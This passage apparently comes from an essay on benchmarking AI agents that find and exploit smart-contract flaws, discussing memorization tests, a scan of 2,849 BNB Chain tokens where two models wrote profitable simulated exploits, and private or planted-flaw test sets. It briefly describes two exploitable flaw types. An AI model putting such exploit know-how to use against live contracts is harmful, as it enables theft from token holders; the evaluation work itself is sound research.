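Even 77 percent is too low to judge individual tasks. If the scores for seen and unseen files followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of unseen files would catch only about 28 percent of the files the model had trained on. With a method that scores 60 percent, such a threshold would catch about 10 percent. A benchmark builder might use SERSEM to estimate whether a collection of files was in the training data, but not to rule out that a particular hack was. The competition covered Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust, so its results may not carry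 over to Solidity.

SERSEM can't run on closed models such as Claude or GPT-5 because it reads the values a model computes internally while processing a file, and only someone with the model's weights has access to these. The simpler tests don't need internal values, but they do need the probability the model gives to a text the tester chooses, such as a postmortem.

Some closed models offer a partial substitute. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI and Google can return probabilities for text their models generate themselves. They use those probabilities, along with how closely the generated code matches the reference solution and whether it passes the tests. To learn what memorized answers look like, they train a stand-in model on half of a benchmark and compare the model's answers on the two halves.

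Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on small open models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They also applied the method to StarCoder-7B, whose training data is known to contain 108 problems from one programming benchmark, and identified over 65 percent of them. It is unclear whether the method would work on a large closed model. A strong model can pass tests and write code close to the reference solution through programming skill, and a classifier trained on a weaker substitute model could mistake this for memorization.

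For smart contracts, testers also have to choose which text to test. A model may have learned about SafeMoon from BeInCrypto, CertiK, a DeFiHackLabs script or a translation of any of them. A negative result for one of these texts does not rule out exposure to the others.

### The scan of 2,849 contracts

The surest way to rule out recall of a published hack is to test contracts that nobody has hacked. On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. They allowed one attempt per contract and simulated all trades. They chose the contracts with the following filters.

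| Filter | Contracts remaining |
|---|---|
| Deployed on BNB Chain between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the ERC-20 standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Source code posted on the block explorer | 23,500 |
| At least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges | 2,849 |

Both agents found the same two flaws and wrote exploits that made $3,694 in simulation. In one contract, the developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, so calling a function meant to estimate rewards credited tokens to the caller. The other contract let anyone name themselves as the recipient of fees when the token's creator hadn't chosen one. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

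The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and made a profit of $218 for the whole scan. That profit is small and depends on two contracts, though Xiao and colleagues present it as proof that such attacks can be profitable.

The scan is stronger evidence about memory than any test on past hacks. No postmortem of either flaw existed, so the models can't have trained on one, whatever their cutoffs. The agents couldn't have looked up an attack transaction either, because nobody had yet exploited either flaw. The scan doesn't rule out that the models used knowledge of similar flaws. Missing permissions and missing checks are among the most common flaws in the public record, and both models were presumably trained on descriptions of many of them. A contract could also contain code copied from a project with a published flaw.

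The scan can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts were exploitable. Two finds amount to 0.07 percent of the contracts, but most of the others probably had no flaw that would yield a profit. Both agents had a perfect score if only two contracts were exploitable, but found just 5 percent if 40 were. SCONE-bench's 65 percent for Opus 4.5 on recent hacks does have a known denominator, because every contract in that test had a flaw that an attacker had used.

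The true number of exploitable contracts could be much higher than the two that both agents found in the scan, because two language models are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice, multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same calculation for the scan gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 exploitable contracts, with none missed, but it assumes that each agent's finds are independent of the other's.

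Human review of a random sample wouldn't help much. If 10 of the 2,849 contracts were exploitable, a sample of 100 would include about 0.35 of them on average. A tester could follow all the contracts for a year and count the thefts that used a flaw already present at the time of the scan. That count would be a minimum for the flaws the agents missed, since attackers may never bother with a contract that holds $1,000.

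A scan can still be used to compare agents by how many flaws each finds in the same contracts, even if the total number of flaws is unknown. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two, so the scan doesn't show which is better. Xiao and colleagues have also published both flaws and the exploits, so a later model may find them because they were in its training data, and each new comparison needs a new set of contracts.

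### Unpublished audit findings and purpose-built contracts

To measure a success rate without published answers, a benchmark builder needs flaws that are known but private. Security firms have records of such flaws in audit reports that their clients never released. The code comes from real projects and the number of known flaws is fixed, so an agent's detection rate is the share of those flaws it finds.

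A flaw may be public even when the report describing it is private. If the project's code is in a public repository, the commit that fixed the flaw is there too, and a commit that adds one missing check reveals most of the answer. The builder should search the repository's history and leave out any flaw whose fix is visible. Testing a closed model also means sending the code to its developer, so the builder needs terms that keep the code out of training and should retire tasks after a few rounds of testing.

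Private reports also get less scrutiny. OpenZeppelin could dispute four of EVMbench's newest findings because it could read them, but nobody can check a private report from outside the firm that holds it. A working exploit for every flaw and a review by someone outside the firm would partly make up for this. The set would still contain only flaws that human reviewers found, so an agent that finds a flaw they missed would get no credit unless a person checks its extra findings.

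Purpose-built contracts give more control because the builder knows where each flaw is, can write as many tasks as the budget allows, and can make a flawless version of each contract. Without the flawless versions, a model that reports flaws everywhere would look good on detection rate. After renaming, the models Susan and colleagues tested reported the flaw in 31 percent of flawed contracts and 23 percent of flawless ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The researchers left out the most expensive models and gave the others no tools for running code, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents would do.

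A contract written for a test can still end up in training data. The suite that Susan and colleagues adapted had been public since 2024, and any of their models could have trained on it. Invented contracts also tend to be simpler than real ones, and a single file with one planted flaw doesn't test whether an agent can carry out an attack across several contracts. People who plant flaws usually choose known types, so a set of such contracts may reward familiarity with textbook cases.

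Private copies of real projects, with the old flaw repaired and a new one planted, avoid some of these problems. They keep the surrounding contracts and market conditions of a forked chain, and the new flaw has never been public. They take more work to build because each needs a tested repair and a tested exploit.

A builder with a private set of tasks can compare an agent's scores on it and on a public benchmark, but the comparison is useful only if the two are about equally hard. The builder can check this by running fuzzers such as VERITE and ItyFuzz, which can't memorize past hacks, on both. If a fuzzer solves 40 percent of the tasks in each set, while an agent solves 60 percent of the public tasks and 35 percent of the private ones, a difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation for the agent's lower private score. The check is rough because some flaws that are easy for a fuzzer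 to find are hard for a language model, and the reverse.
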